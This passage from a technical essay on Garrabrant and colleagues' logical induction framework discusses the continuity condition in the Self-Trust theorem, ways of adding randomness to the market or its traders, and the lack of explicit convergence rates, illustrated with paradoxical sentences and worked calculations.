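The difference affects a theorem called Self-Trust, which states, roughly, that the market's current price for a sentence, conditional on its later price being $p$ or more, is at least $p$. With a sharp condition, $\phi_n$ is a counterexample for $p = 0.5$, because a later price of 50 cents or more makes $\phi_n$ false. The theorem therefore uses a condition that takes effect gradually, as a soft bin does.

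If $p$ is 0.49 and the condition takes full effect at 0.495, a later price near 50 cents fully meets the condition, and the present price, also about 50 cents, is above 49 cents as the theorem requires. If $p$ is 0.50 instead, the later price is so close to 50 cents that the condition has almost no effect, and the theorem requires almost nothing. The condition is gradual partly to accommodate the traders, but also because a market that trusted its future prices under a sharp condition would be wrong about $\phi_n$.

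One answer to the critic is that no deterministic price could pass the excluded test, however much computing power the market has. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that something like continuity is strictly necessary if a market is to have accurate beliefs about itself. The sharp test is also of little use for comparing prices, because every price fails it. If $\theta$ is 80 cents, a market that prices every $\chi_n$ at 10 cents fails, and so does one whose prices approach 80 cents. A continuous test distinguishes them, because every sentence priced at 10 cents is true and a trader can keep buying.

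The other answer appeals to finite precision. Continuity guarantees that a small enough shift in prices changes a trader's order by as little as one likes. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret it slightly too strongly, to mean that such a shift doesn't affect the trader's behaviour, but an order on a sloping line changes a little with every shift. The standard is still demanding, because the slopes may become steeper every day. A critic who thinks a tenth of a cent is too coarse can halve that width daily, and the market still has to withstand the resulting tests in the long run.

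Finite precision is less convincing as a description of the prices themselves, because they are exact fractions that someone with enough time can compare with $4/5$ by ordinary arithmetic. The restriction makes sense for people who must commit before the price is set and can't compute it in time, but less so for a historian who studies the complete record years later. The historian will find the market as badly calibrated on these sentences as the critic claims, but can no longer bet at the old prices. The critic is therefore right that the market isn't classically calibrated. Instead, the market is protected against everyone who must trade in time under the continuity rule.

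### Adding a coin to the market

In a footnote, Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could give a logical inductor access to randomness by adding one random bit to the market each day, but they don't discuss it further. The effect would depend on how the market used the bits.

The simplest way to use the coin tosses is to have the market predict them. The language gets a new sentence for each day, stating that the day's toss lands heads, and the deductive process reports the result. The original definitions don't allow this, because a program must be able to list the axioms, and no program can list the results of real coin tosses. The traders would also need to see the reports, since they couldn't compute them. Such a market could learn to price future tosses correctly, but the paradox would remain. The history, which now includes the earlier tosses, would still fix the market's price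 for $\chi_n$, and $\chi_n$ would still be true exactly when that price was below $\theta$.

The market could instead use the bits to round its prices at random. It would first compute an unrounded price, at which traders buy and sell, and then post one of the two neighbouring multiples of 10 cents, chosen at random so that the posted price equals the unrounded price on average. This takes more than one bit a day, but the principle is the same. A paradoxical sentence could then refer either to the posted price or to the distribution from which the market draws it.

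In the first case, a random draw determines how the market rounds its price, and a sentence is true if the posted price is below 80 cents, as with the leaked forecast. For an unrounded price $p$ between 0.7 and 0.8, the sentence is true with probability $8 - 10p$, so the price equals the probability at $p = 8/11$, or about 72.7 cents. A trader who runs the market's program learns only the odds, so unlimited computing time no longer reveals the outcome.

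The posted prices still fail the bin test, because the sentence is true whenever the market posts 70 cents and false whenever it posts 80 cents. The absolute calibration score is

$$\tfrac{8}{11}\times 0.3 + \tfrac{3}{11}\times 0.8 \approx 0.44,$$

compared with 0.32 for the market without a coin. It would also be a mistake to let orders react to the posted price and trade at it. An order that buys at 70 cents and sells at 80 cents can be continuous, since it has 10 cents in which to change direction, and it would win every time.

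The sentence can instead refer to the distribution, and be true if the unrounded price is below 75 cents. For unrounded prices between 70 and 80 cents, this means that the market is more likely to post 70 cents than 80. The sentence's truth is then settled before the draw. The unrounded price approaches 75 cents, so the market posts 70 and 80 cents about equally often, both when the sentences are true and when they are false. At times when 75% of the sentences so far have been true, about 75% are true after either posted price. The score is then about 0.05, half the spacing of the grid, as with random rounding in the weather game.

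This good score recurs infinitely often but need not last. The random draws don't reveal outcomes any sooner, so the frequency of truth can still fluctuate. A trader with unlimited time can still compute the unrounded price and win every bet.

| | Sentence about the posted price | Sentence about the unrounded price |
|---|---|---|
| When its truth is settled | after the draw | before the draw |
| What a trader learns by running the market | only the odds | whether the sentence is true |
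| Bin tests on the posted prices | fail | small error infinitely often |

### Giving the coin to the traders

Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest a variant in which the randomness is in what the traders observe. The traders can't see prices and can only request sample truth values for a sentence, each of which is true with probability equal to the sentence's price. The market must almost surely avoid exploitation by any of these traders.

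Suppose a trader draws 100 samples and buys a share if fewer than 80 are true. It buys about 85% of the time at a price of 75 cents, 44% at 80 cents and 7% at 85 cents. The chance of buying is a polynomial in the price, so it varies continuously even though the trader's rule has a sharp cutoff. Sampling smooths the traders' responses in the same way that random rounding smooths the forecaster's announcements.

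Sampling gives finite precision a concrete cause, but it also makes the traders less precise. A trader with a million samples on day 1,000 would typically misjudge a price near 80 cents by 0.04 cents. In the original framework, an order on the same day can switch between buying and selling within a price range $2^{-1000}$ wide. The price of a paradoxical sentence might therefore stay much further from the threshold with sampling.

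They also suggest letting an order specify a range of acceptable trades. For example, a trader could buy one share below 80 cents, sell one above, and accept any trade between these two at exactly 80 cents. The market can then set the price at 80 cents and trade nothing. The order still jumps from buying to selling at 80 cents, but the trader no longer chooses which trade to make at that price.

### What the guarantees cost

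Unlike the theorems for the weather game, those for logical inductors give no explicit rates. When Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns a price "in a timely manner", they mean that for every margin there is a day after which the price of the $n$-th sentence on day $n$ is within that margin of its target, with no limit on how late that day may come.

A calculation for the logical induction algorithm shows how little one can conclude about early prices. Suppose the first trader on TradingFirm's list buys a full share of $\chi_n$ when it costs 75 cents or less, with $\theta$ at 80 cents, and then waits for the outcome. Its possible loss stays below \$1, so the version with a \$1 budget trades without interference. The limit on a trader's gains is $3\cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars, which is \$12 here because $k = b = 1$. Each full purchase earns at least 25 cents, so the trader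 can complete at most 48 of them.

Learning can still be slow, because between purchases the trader has to wait until the deductive process settles the sentence it bought. If a sentence about day $n$ took until day $2^n$ to settle, the purchases could fall on days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. The last would fall on a day whose number is a tower of 48 twos, each the exponent of the one before. This trader's purchases don't rule out the market underpricing the paradoxical sentences until then. Other traders may correct the price sooner, but the criterion doesn't specify when.

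Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time it takes to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices need to settle, but they leave its form open. Someone who cares about a single conjecture also can't restrict the market's computation to that sentence, and must run an impractically slow computation that prices many others as well. Random bits wouldn't remove the long waits for outcomes, because those come from the time it takes to find out which sentences are true.
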